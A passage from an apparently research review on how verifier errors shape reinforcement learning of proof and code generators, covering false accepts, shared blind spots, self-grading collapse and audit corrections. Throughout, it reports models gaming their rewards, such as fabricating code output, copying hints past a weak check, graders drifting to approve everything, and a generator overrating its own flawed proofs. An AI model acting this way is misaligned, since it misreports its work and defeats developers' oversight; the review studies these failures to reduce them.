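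Rad and colleagues prove this for the idealised equation. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to write Python programs, adding artificial errors to the reward, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on verifier errors, explains that only J matters in this setting because GRPO compares responses within each group, which cancels any credit the verifier gives right and wrong responses alike.

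In the invented example, J starts at 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, so this theory predicts that wrong proofs will disappear. But by round 4, nearly all the remaining wrong proofs are in the blind spot, so the false-accept rate has risen to 98% and J has fallen to −0.03. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may drift during training, in which case J gives only the direction of learning at that moment. When errors are systematic, J measured before training is a poor guide to how training will end.

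Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested systematic errors directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer, and corrupted the verifier in controlled ways. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. Rejecting right answers that used a particular format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format.

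Systematic false accepts did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right one, the false-accept rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned a reward, and accuracy stopped improving. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly added it to ordinary solutions, and accuracy levelled off below its normal value. When it was "python", they wrote code and made up its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

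The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Accuracy could collapse completely even when the false-accept rate was very low at the start. One error pattern made accuracy collapse, while a symmetric version with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

The simple training model settles at 81% when the verifier never rejects a right answer, but the "python" collapse happened under that same condition. The difference is probably because a generator chooses an approach before it knows whether the result will be right. In the example, 930 proofs avoid the blind spot. Without false rejects, 300 of them pass because they are right and 140 pass by mistake, so their average reward is 0.47. Proofs in the blind spot get a reward of 1. If training can only choose between these two approaches, and each keeps its pass rate, the blind-spot approach grows from 7% to 60% of all proofs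 in four rounds. The 81% figure is therefore optimistic for any problem that the generator often fails when it doesn't use the blind spot.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* used artificial error patterns on simple sums. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), with predictions fixed in advance, studied errors that arise naturally in the test suites used to reward model-written code. With training, the share of false accepts fell in one of the three families tested and stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up run that was twice as long. Still, close to half of the reward that the suites gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs.

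This is good evidence that drift is not inevitable, but a blind spot may take much longer to spread than these runs lasted. A test suite with gaps also isn't trained on the same text as the generator, so it is less likely than a language-model verifier to miss the generator's most common mistakes.

### The conjecture that blind-spot errors persist

The loop in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* retrains a small model, the student, on the questions where the verifier rejected its answers, using replacement answers from a stronger model. Let q be the share of the student's answers that are wrong, and let β be the false-accept rate, the share of those wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Then a share q(1 − β) of the student's answers are visible errors, which training corrects, and a share qβ are blind errors, which never reach the training data.

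The conjecture is that training reduces the errors the verifier catches but not the ones it accepts. If the student is wrong 40% of the time at first and the verifier accepts half of those errors, users would still get wrong answers about 20% of the time after any amount of training. The actual rate may be lower, because learning from the caught errors may also fix some of the accepted ones.

The paper gives two causes of a large β, shared failure modes (the shared blind spots of the first section) and a capability gap. A stronger student makes subtler errors, so a weaker verifier misses more of them even if the two models share no failure modes.

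The paper's measurements support only the second cause. The students were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the verifiers were OpenAI models, and known final answers showed which solutions were wrong. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. On harder problems, with the student fixed at 7 billion parameters, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted 5% to 9%. GPT-4.1's low rate was partly due to strictness, since it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. The study did not test the prediction that a verifier from the student's own family would have a larger blind spot.

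The paper proves a version of the conjecture for a simple linear model. Each round of training removes a fixed fraction of the visible errors, and some of that improvement spills over to the blind errors, which the verifier misses. If the set of blind errors never changes, the final error rate is qβ minus the total spillover. But the result follows almost directly from the assumption that training gives no direct signal about blind errors, so the proof is weak evidence about how real models behave.

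A simulated test on a task with ten possible answers gives a rough idea of the spillover. The student started with an error rate of 43.8%, and the verifier accepted 76.4% of the errors, so the predicted floor was 33.4%. The error rate among delivered answers levelled off lower, at 24.9%, so learning from visible errors also fixed some of the blind ones. With a perfect verifier, the error rate fell to zero.

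The floor has not yet appeared in a language model, because retraining made every small student worse. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter student, the verifier's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. The run used a single random seed, so another run might go differently, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of seed. A verifier cannot count the errors it misses, so its estimate can stay low whether or not the student is improving.

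A proof generator rewarded by its verifier is worse off than this student, because reinforcement learning rewards the answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. The closest variant in the simulation, which also feeds accepted answers back as training examples, levelled off at 29.6%. The paper predicts that stronger reinforcement could push the error rate above qβ, though this never happened in the simulation.

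### Why the training record cannot fix the problem

Moya and colleagues study reinforcement learning directly. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct response, and they treat training as a smooth process that follows the exact gradient of the reward. Under these assumptions, they prove when errors make up a growing share of the accepted responses.

Let q now be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. For each group of responses, there is a direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises the logarithm of the group's total probability fastest. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be these gradients for right responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. The share q grows exactly when

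(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term measures whether changes that favour right responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right responses. This could happen if learning the style of a finished proof helps the generator produce plausible wrong proofs more than right ones. The term can also be negative, which holds accepted errors back. The second term is never negative and grows with q if the gradients stay the same, so accepted errors can speed up their own spread.

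The simple training model has no such feedback. When two kinds of proof earn equal rewards, it leaves their ratio unchanged. In a neural network, the same weights affect every kind of proof, so accepted errors can become more common relative to correct proofs even if both always pass. Moya and colleagues simulated a small example with three starting values of q. The reward kept rising in all three cases, but accuracy rose throughout the recorded period only when q started at 0.1. It rose and then fell at 0.3, and fell from the start at 0.5.

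They also prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing right responses. They compare two worlds with the same verifier, where the accepted responses that are right in one world are wrong in the other, and vice versa. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the training records are identical and any correction based on them changes the generator in the same way. A change that reduces accepted errors in one world therefore reduces right responses in the other.

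The theorem covers common safeguards, such as a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty limits how much the generator changes but doesn't ensure that it changes in the right direction. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds for every possible assignment of right and wrong. A developer who knows some mathematics can exclude many of those assignments, and a safeguard may work well on a particular task.

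### What true labels can correct

Moya and colleagues propose adding information from audits, each of which gives the true label of one accepted response. Their correction pushes the generator away from the errors that audits find, after removing any component of the push that would change how fast the acceptance rate is rising. Accepted responses are either correct or wrong, so a push that lowers the probability of accepted errors without affecting the acceptance rate must raise the probability of accepted correct responses by the same amount.

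The audits correct the generator and leave the verifier unchanged. It would still accept the same wrong responses if the generator wrote them.

Moya and colleagues prove that the correction reduces accepted errors and increases correct responses whenever it is stronger than the pull from the verifier's reward. Their proof assumes that audits cover every accepted error the generator might write. Auditing only some of these errors can still work if they push the generator in roughly the same direction as the full set would. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, the correction is no longer guaranteed to increase correct responses.

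To test the theory on a language model, they gave Qwen2-0.5B a task with an easy way to cheat. The model had to replace six digits according to a table, producing a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject.

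After 20 rounds of GRPO, the results on test problems, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

| | Accepted by the verifier | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with an audit of every accepted answer | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with an audit of a quarter of accepted answers | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run. A simpler correction, without the step that protects the acceptance rate, eventually reached similar accuracy, but more slowly. With full auditing, 66% of the simpler correction's answers were right after five rounds, compared with 85% for the full method.

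This is strong evidence that rewards can rise while accuracy collapses, and that a few true labels can reverse the trend on a task like this one. It is weaker evidence about how often either would happen with proofs. Moya and colleagues taught the model to copy hints before reinforcement learning began, and over half of the answers the verifier accepted at that point were already wrong. Nearly all the errors were also of one kind, so each audit that caught a copied hint taught the model something about the others. A proof generator may rely on many unrelated false claims, and auditing one would help little with the rest.

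Proof audits also need experts. At 15 minutes per proof, 72 audits would take a manageable 18 hours, but a larger model with many kinds of error would need far more. In the simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, auditing a random 40% of all answers lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most of the audits fell on answers that the verifier could already judge correctly.

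## Reports from systems that train writer and grader together

The training models in the previous section keep the verifier fixed while the generator changes. Developers of working systems usually retrain the verifier too. Retraining could remove a blind spot or entrench it, depending on where the labels come from. In DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, retraining could have had either effect, because people supplied the labels at first and models supplied them at the end.

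### Whose judgement trains DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues started with 17,503 competition problems from the Art of Problem Solving website. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts graded a random sample. A proof earned 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its logic was sound but it had minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it had a fatal error or a critical gap. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to reproduce these grades, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the experts' grade.

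That reward ignores the reasons for a grade, so a verifier could give a flawed proof the right grade while pointing to an error that isn't there. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's written analyses too, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether reported errors are real. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the verifier had been trained to raise that same score. The verifier's grades for the proofs became no more accurate, so the step probably did little to reduce false accepts.

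The generator started as a copy of the verifier, and GRPO trained it on the verifier's grades. At the first training step, the same network wrote and graded proofs in separate prompts, and the weights of the two diverged as the generator trained. At the end of each round, Shao and colleagues merged both skills into one model by rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model on selected good outputs. The next round's verifier started from that merged model. If the generator had learned to rely on a false claim that the verifier accepted, the next verifier could start out accepting it too, and only new labels could correct the error.

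In the earlier rounds, experts supplied the new labels, with several of the verifier's analyses of each proof to help them find errors. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts:

1. The verifier writes many separate analyses of each proof.
2. Several meta-verification checks examine each analysis that reports a problem, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
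3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest grade are valid, the proof gets that grade as its label.
4. If no analysis finds a genuine problem, the proof gets the label 1. The procedure sets aside the remaining unclear cases.

Suppose the procedure runs 32 analyses per proof and labels a proof as flawed if at least one of them validly reports an error. If a single analysis catches some error one time in ten, at least one of the 32 will report it for 97% of the proofs that contain it. The next verifier can then learn from these labels to catch the error more reliably. This is an advantage over the simple loops in the previous section, where such an error usually goes unpenalized.

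An error that the verifier never catches has the opposite effect. The wrong proof gets the label 1, so the next verifier trains on an example that marks it as correct. Repeated checking alone leaves a blind spot unchanged, but this procedure could reinforce it.

Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures. A high overall agreement rate would not rule out the problem, since proofs in the blind spot may be a small share of the total. Having experts grade only the proofs labelled 1 and count how many are wrong would be more informative.

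### Why the generator overrated its own proofs

When Shao and colleagues asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They do not say how often this happened.

The verifier caught these flaws, so they were not blind spots shared by both models. The generator had also started from the verifier's weights, so it had once been able to find them. It may have missed them because it wrote and graded the proof in a single response, as in the code experiments of Khullar and colleagues, where ratings were most inflated when a model rated a patch straight after writing it. Alternatively, training on proof writing may have made the generator worse at checking proofs. Showing the same generator its proof in a fresh conversation would help to separate these explanations, but Shao and colleagues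 report no such test.

Their solution was to reward accurate self-assessment. The generator writes a proof and then grades it on the verifier's scale. The verifier's grade for the proof has a weight of 0.76 in the reward. The other 0.24 depends on how closely the two grades match and on whether the generator's stated reasons pass meta-verification. If the reasons pass in full, the formula gives these rewards.

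| Verifier's grade for the proof | Generator's grade for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the verifier is right, this favours honesty, since a generator that admits to a failed proof earns 0.24 and one that hides the failure earns nothing. But the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier's grade, not by whether the proof is correct. If the generator notices a fatal error that the verifier has missed, it earns 0.76 for admitting the error and giving itself a 0, but 1 for saying nothing and giving itself a 1. In such cases, the bonus for self-assessment trains the generator to agree with the verifier's mistake.

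### Results graded by the system and by experts

Some of the published results rely on the system's own verifier and others on human experts.

| Test | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems at the level of China's national high-school league | The final verifier, by majority of 8 analyses | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| 31 shortlisted problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | The final verifier, by majority of 32 analyses | Scores rise as the generator revises its proofs more often |
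| IMO 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 olympiad-style problems | Experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is a poor test of which model writes better proofs. It uses only one verifier, which is related to DeepSeek's generator but not to the other two models, so an own-error effect would also put DeepSeek's model first. Even without that effect, the verifier could favour DeepSeek's generator, because the generator learned to write proofs that this line of verifiers passes and the other two models never trained against them.

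In the test on shortlisted problems, the generator made 32 separate attempts at each problem, revising each proof up to seven times or until it gave itself full marks. The verifier also gave well-above-average scores to the attempts the generator graded highest. Shao and colleagues conclude that the generator can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones. But the self-assessment bonus had trained the generator to predict the verifier's grades, so the two could agree even when a proof is wrong.

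Experts graded many of the system's proofs of hard problems as correct. In the final search, one model both wrote and checked the proofs. The search ended when a proof passed 64 checks in a row or after 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks and that, on the others, the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs.

This is encouraging, but the contest results provide few chances to observe a false accept, because the system fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the three contests. Even if the verifier correctly rejected the final proofs for the other four, its false-accept rate on such proofs could still be as high as 53% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

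Another weakness of the benchmark result is that DeepSeek's own experts graded its proofs, while the benchmark's creators graded those of the competing systems.

Shao and colleagues report no training run in which a model from another family graded the proofs, so the expert grades cannot show whether the system would have learned more, or picked up fewer false claims, from a different verifier.

### A gold-medal score with two overrated proofs

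Graders outside NVIDIA's control tested a later system, the company's entry to the 2026 Olympiad, which Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. It uses three versions of one model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first is the general release. The second was trained on 414,890 examples of writing, revising and checking proofs, all produced by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The third came from reinforcement learning on proof writing, using the reward design of DeepSeekMath-V2 without its self-assessment part. All three versions wrote proofs in the contest, and the two specially trained ones also checked them.

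The official graders awarded 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. The system earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Its own verifier had given the six proofs roughly 32 points. After the contest, a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 reached about the same total as the verifier. The extra points all came from Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute them to a blind spot that the model graders shared.

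The three outside models share no weights with Nemotron, so this error could not show up as an own-error effect. The error is small, about two points over two proofs, and the official graders had detailed marking schemes that the models lacked.

The system also had a strict acceptance rule that required full marks in all 16 judgements. Under this rule, it accepted the four proofs that later earned full marks and neither of the other two. Only the average grades were too generous, but training loops base rewards on that kind of grade.

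Moshkov and colleagues also tested each version on its own, with one model writing, checking and revising proofs for 30 problems. They accepted a proof only if at least 60 judgements were readable and all of them gave full marks. The outside jury then graded the accepted proofs out of 7.

| Models used | Problems with an accepted proof | Jury's points for accepted proofs | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
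| General release | 23 | 145 of 161 | 16 |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 23 | 152 of 161 | 9 |
| Version trained on DeepSeek's examples | 21 | 147 of 147 | 0 |
| All three together | 25 | 167 of 175 | 8 |

The general release lost 16 points, so the jury found fault with at least three of its accepted proofs, despite 60 or more unanimous passes from the model that wrote them. The jury marked down none of the proofs accepted by the version trained on DeepSeek's examples. A model can therefore judge its own proofs strictly, at least as far as other models can tell. Much of this version's checking skill came from another developer's model, which may have helped it notice errors that the general release misses.

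In a separate test, each version judged the same 300 proofs eight times. The proofs came from the run that used all three versions, and the jury's verdicts were again treated as correct. When a proof had to pass all eight times to be accepted, the general release accepted 31.6% of the wrong proofs, the reinforcement-learning version 12.4% and the version trained on DeepSeek's examples 4.5%. That last version also rejected 69% of the right proofs. The sample had many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so these rates do not apply to ordinary proofs.

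The same test shows how much the mistakes of related models overlap. The strictest version accepted eight wrong proofs. If the general release's errors were independent, it would have accepted two or three of those eight, but it accepted six. The reinforcement-learning version accepted two, compared with one expected by chance. The numbers are small, but they suggest that related versions share some of their mistakes and that different training can still remove many of them.

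All 24 judgements passed both of the remaining faulty proofs. One had only a small formal slip, for which the jury deducted one point. The other relied on the false symmetry claim that the columns in the problem can be freely reordered, and a counterexample disproves its final answer. More repetitions or a stricter voting rule would not have caught this error, since none of the three versions ever detected it.

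### How a shared model can learn to grade badly

DeepSeek alternates between the two roles, training the verifier on labels before the generator learns from its grades. The order matters because verifiers tend to be lenient early in training. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to judge proofs, rewarding only the final verdict. At first the models often missed the decisive error and accepted the proof. The standard form of GRPO reinforced this habit because of how it treats length.

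Rejecting a proof takes more words than accepting one, because the verifier has to locate and explain a flaw. GRPO gives every response the same total influence on training and divides it among the words. If an acceptance is 500 words long and a rejection 5,000, each word of the acceptance has ten times the influence. When a brief acceptance happens to be right, training strongly reinforces it. In the test run with this weighting, the verifier's analyses shrank until they were nearly empty, while the reward still looked good.

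The mix of training examples probably contributes too. According to the published breakdown, about two thirds of the 20,904 labelled proofs are correct. If training samples them evenly, a verifier that accepts every proof would be rewarded about two thirds of the time.

Yang, Wang and colleagues stabilised training by blending this weighting with one that gives every word equal influence. Equal weighting alone made the analyses grow ever longer. They also used another model to discard garbled analyses that happened to end in the right verdict. In the failed runs they inspected, severe collapse often followed within 5 to 10 training steps after such analyses appeared. Grading was still lenient with these fixes. On 97 wrong proofs with human labels, the smallest model's false-accept rate fell from about 56% to about 43%.

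They trained only a verifier. If a system trained a generator together with a verifier that started out untrained, the generator would get its first rewards when the verifier was most lenient.

The clearest collapse comes from a study of instruction following, where a program can check the results. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. A verifier checked each response against a checklist, and the reward was based on the share of items it judged satisfied. The score is the percentage of test prompts on which the model followed the instructions.

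| Verifier | Training steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0 | 73.9 |
| The model itself, with both roles training together | 400 | 55.1 |
| The starting model, kept fixed | 200 | 73.8 |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate and stronger model | 200 | 82.4 |

Dash and colleagues call the drop to 55.1 an always-yes collapse, because the verifier drifts towards approving nearly every item. They give two reasons why sharing weights encourages this. First, the responses a model finds easiest to write may also be those on which it is most overconfident as a verifier, which is much the same idea as a shared blind spot. Second, every update changes both roles, so the model can raise its reward either by writing better responses or by becoming an easier grader, and training does not favor better writing.

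The fixed copy helps separate the two causes because it had the generator's initial gaps and habits, but training could not make it more lenient. The score did not change, so the collapse seems to come mainly from updating both roles together. The result also suggests that a verifier no better than the generator may improve it little, even if it does no harm.

This is the closest available comparison of shared and separate weights, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. GPT-OSS-20B is a better verifier than the Command model, so its advantage may come from skill rather than from having separate weights. The runs also differed in length, and none involved proofs.

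Several safeguards together produced the score of 77.0. The model trained as a verifier on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, each checklist item received eight votes, and a penalty discouraged approvals on responses that had failed overall. The labels for its own responses came from the model's confident votes, much as in the last two rounds of DeepSeekMath-V2. The examples with known labels gave training a standard that the model could not change.

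DeepSeekMath-V2 has a simpler way to keep its verifier from learning to accept every proof. It alternates between training the generator and training the verifier, and it trains the verifier on labels, so the verifier's reward does not rise with the generator's. This removes the incentive to grade leniently, but it does not correct errors that the generator and verifier share.

### Other collapse modes and the need for true labels

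In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) simultaneously trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and to compare pairs of them. Hidden tests determine whether each program is correct, and the results are used to reward both the writer and the verifier. The verifier scores each program in a pair from 0 to 1, and its reward is higher the closer its scores are to the test results.

The first attempts at such joint training failed in two ways. In one, which Singh and colleagues call the safe bet collapse, the verifier scored every program near 0.5. A score of 0.5 always earns half the reward, which is what a verifier that can't tell right from wrong would average by guessing, but without the risk. They fixed this by giving no reward for scores more than 0.2 from the truth, which forces the verifier to commit to a judgment.

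DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards its verifier in much the same way. A grade of 0.5 is never more than half a point from the experts' grade, so it always earns at least half of the grade reward. Shao and colleagues do not report that the verifier collapsed to giving every proof this grade. The meta-verifier may have prevented it, because a verifier that found a minor fault in every proof would have to invent many of them.

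The other failure was the empty solution loop. If the verifier trained on pairs of wrong programs, the model could drift towards writing empty or obviously wrong ones, because they were easy to judge correctly and so earned the verifier reward. Singh and colleagues now train the verifier only on pairs with at least one right program, which they identify with tests. A proof system without outside labels could not apply this rule, because its verifier has to determine which proofs are right.

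Singh and colleagues chose comparisons because verifiers that score programs one at a time tend to give too many of them high scores. In one example, a verifier gave the top score to 12 of 16 programs, although only 4 were correct. Choosing the better of two answers worked better on every code and mathematics benchmark they report. But a comparison can favour one of two wrong answers without showing that both are wrong. If every proof in a group fails on a hard problem, a reward based on comparisons would still push the generator towards one of the failed proofs.

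A verifier can also learn to reject every solution. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes training a generator and verifier together without true labels, treating the majority answer as correct. In a comparison run that combined this majority vote with an existing training method, most of the verifier's examples were wrong answers, and it came to reject everything. Accuracy after self-correction fell from about 45% to nearly zero, and first-answer accuracy then broke down too. Training stayed stable with equal numbers of accepted and rejected solutions and a different training algorithm.

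Whether a verifier collapses into accepting everything or rejecting everything seems to depend on which one its reward makes easier. Always accepting is rewarded when the verifier benefits from the generator's reward or when most examples are right, and always rejecting is rewarded when most examples are wrong. Developers would notice a verifier that rejects everything, since the generator's reward would vanish, but a lenient verifier is harder to notice because the reward keeps rising.

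### The case for sharing weights

Despite these risks, developers have reasons to use one model for both roles. One is that learning to check may also teach a model to write. Singh and colleagues allowed eight attempts per problem in each training run. One model used all eight to write programs, while another, V1, used four to write and four to check. V1 still solved more problems on its first try, by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of the LiveCodeBench test and by 8.7 points on CodeContests.

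*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) reports a similar result for code. Removing the verifier role from joint training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lowered its average score on five benchmarks from 35.9 to 33.5. Shao and colleagues presumably expected a similar benefit when they started each generator from a trained verifier, but they did not test whether it helped.

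The results on code support training one model to both write and check programs, but they provide little evidence about letting the model supply its own reward. In V1, only the hidden tests reward the programs, and the verifier's scores never reach the generator during training, so even a strong own-error effect could not corrupt the generator's reward. A proof generator could likewise be trained to check proofs while a different verifier rewards the proofs it writes.

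Another argument is that the verifier has to keep pace with the generator, whose errors become subtler as it improves. In V1, the verifier trains on programs the current model has just written. When Singh and colleagues instead used programs the starting model had written before training, the final system did worse on every benchmark. Both versions used one shared network, though, so the experiment supports only retraining the verifier on the current model's programs, which can also be done with a separate verifier.

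Saving computing resources is a more direct argument for shared weights. A separate verifier needs its own memory and computing power, and its own training if it learns during the run. The extra computing can still be modest. NVIDIA's reinforcement-learning run for the Olympiad used 128 computing nodes to train the model, 128 to generate proofs and 16 to judge them, so judging used about 6% of the nodes. That share would have been higher if the judge had also been learning.

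Sharing weights also doesn't remove the need for good labels, which may cost more than the computing. Yang, Wang and colleagues estimate that labeling their training proofs by hand would take at least 1,200 hours. They cut this to under 100 hours by keeping only proofs on which three models agreed and having people check samples from each source.

Dash and colleagues add that self-verification works when no stronger judge is available. This matters most to a developer whose model already checks proofs better than any other, because switching to another company's model might reduce shared errors but also weaken the verifier. Relying on the model itself is difficult too. In Dash and colleagues' experiment, a fixed copy with exactly the generator's abilities produced no improvement when used as the verifier. DeepSeek addresses this by giving the verifier many attempts at each proof, so that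 it can find errors a single reading would miss. This can make a model a better judge of its own work, as long as it sometimes sees the error.

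## Separating the roles: what has been tried and how far it helps

A developer who doesn't want a model to be the only judge of its own proofs can choose a grader that shares less with the generator. The options below are ordered from most shared to least.

| Grader | What it still shares with the generator | Leniency | Self-preference | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same weights in a fresh conversation | Everything except the conversation | Stays | Shrinks, because nothing marks the proof as the model's own | Stay |
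| A separately trained checkpoint | The starting weights | Shrinks if the training labels are good | Unknown | Shrink where the labels expose them |
| A model from another family | Probably much of the training text | Depends on the model | Disappears | Shrink by an uncertain amount |
| A formal proof checker | The formal statement, if the generator wrote it | Disappears | Disappears | Disappear, except for misread problems |
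| A human expert | Nothing from training | Mostly disappears | Disappears | Mostly disappear |

Grading in a fresh conversation requires almost no extra resources. The graders described later need labels, computing power or expert time, or work only on some kinds of problem.

### The same weights with a better procedure

*QED* first used one model in both roles, in separate calls. The verifier still missed subtle flaws, which the paper attributes to reasoning habits that the two roles shared. It reports more frequent false accepts at this stage, which it says led to "a more independent verification stage".

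In the later design, the verifier gets only the problem and the finished proof, which it checks in six phases. In the first five, it compares what the proof establishes with the original problem word by word, checks that the proof covers every part, looks up each cited theorem in its source, checks that the subgoals add up to the main claim, and applies any rules an expert has added. It checks the proof step by step only if the proof passes all five. The system can also assign the roles to models from different developers, but for each problem it solved, one model filled every role, so the successful runs tested a better procedure with the same model writing and judging the proofs.

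The team did not measure the improvement. They give no false-accept rate for the early design and did not run the two designs on the same proofs. Their ablations (test runs with one component removed) used two probability problems and removed either the citation rules, the tags that mark the hardest steps, or the planning stage. None of the ablations used the earlier form of the verifier.

*QED* tested its final system with GPT-5.5 as the verifier. The verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed with all 17. With so few acceptances, as many as 20% of the proofs it accepts could be wrong (the upper end of a 95% interval). The false-accept rate, meaning the share of wrong proofs that the verifier accepts, was probably much lower. If nearly all of the other 197 candidates were wrong, a rate above about 2% would be unlikely, although many candidates were revisions of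 one another, so they are weaker evidence than 197 independent proofs would be. *QED* doesn't report how many correct proofs the verifier rejected. The five solved projects cost between about $50 and $1,000 each.

This is a good record for a model that checks its own proofs of open problems, and the citation phase may explain part of it. Suppose a proof cites the false claim about bounded derivatives from the first section as a known theorem. A verifier that would make the same mistake would normally accept the claim, but it will not find the theorem if it has to look it up in a published source. The check does not help if the proof uses the claim without a citation.

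In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof as a set of short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The same model then checks each module separately, assuming the conclusions of the modules it depends on, and a final call turns the reported errors into a verdict. In one example, a wrong solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad showed that a set cannot contain both d and −d, but a later lemma used this as if all nonzero elements of the set had the same sign. The mismatch is easy to see when the lemma appears next to the exact statement it relies on.

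Barkallah and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini. On the competition proofs of Pandit and colleagues, it found about 90% of the wrong steps, no more than an ordinary check, but raised fewer false alarms. On 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, it found clearly more errors than the ordinary check. The gain on long papers suggests that some apparent blind spots are due to lost attention, which a developer can fix without changing the weights. But a model that mistakes a false lemma for a true one will still accept it in a separate module. Rewriting the proof also adds the risk that the model will repair a flaw without flagging it, so Barkallah and colleagues include an optional step that compares the translation with the original.

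### Training a separate verifier on expert labels

Kong and colleagues built a verifier by training Intern-S2-Preview-35B further on proofs that experts had labelled. A generator built from the same model would share the verifier's starting weights, but the verifier would have learned from the experts' labels what it had been missing.

They tested each stage of the training on 94 held-out proofs. The table restates their results as error rates.

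| Verifier | Wrong proofs passed | Right proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B before training | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for the right verdict | 32.7% | 34.5% |
| Rewarded for the right verdict and reasons | 27.9% | 33.9% |
| With more expert labels on difficult proofs | 20.2% | 43.2% |
| With repaired proofs added as right examples | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| The same verifier, when all eight passes must accept | 15.0% | 20.6% |
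| GPT-5.5 at its highest setting | 20.0% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.2% | 35.0% |

The final pipeline has a "balanced" F1 of 82.1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs it passes (79.4%) and the share of wrong proofs it rejects (85.0%). GPT-5.5 scores 70.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.9.

Most of the trained verifier's lead over GPT-5.5 comes from accepting more correct proofs. With a single pass, it is no better at rejecting wrong proofs, accepting 23% of them against 20% for GPT-5.5. It does better only with eight passes, when it accepts 15%, but GPT-5.5 did not get eight passes. The published percentages fit a test set of 60 wrong and 34 correct proofs, so 15% would be nine wrong proofs, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 27%. GPT-5.5 also seems to apply a stricter standard than the experts. Across the full benchmark, Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of its 95 rejections of correct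 proofs to excessive strictness about conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or notation.

Running the verifier eight times instead of once cut its false-accept rate only from 23% to 15%. If all wrong proofs were equally hard to catch, the rate would have fallen to almost nothing, so the verifier misses most of the errors that get past a single pass nearly every time. Expert labels reduced the starting model's blind spots, but repeated checks removed few of those that remained.

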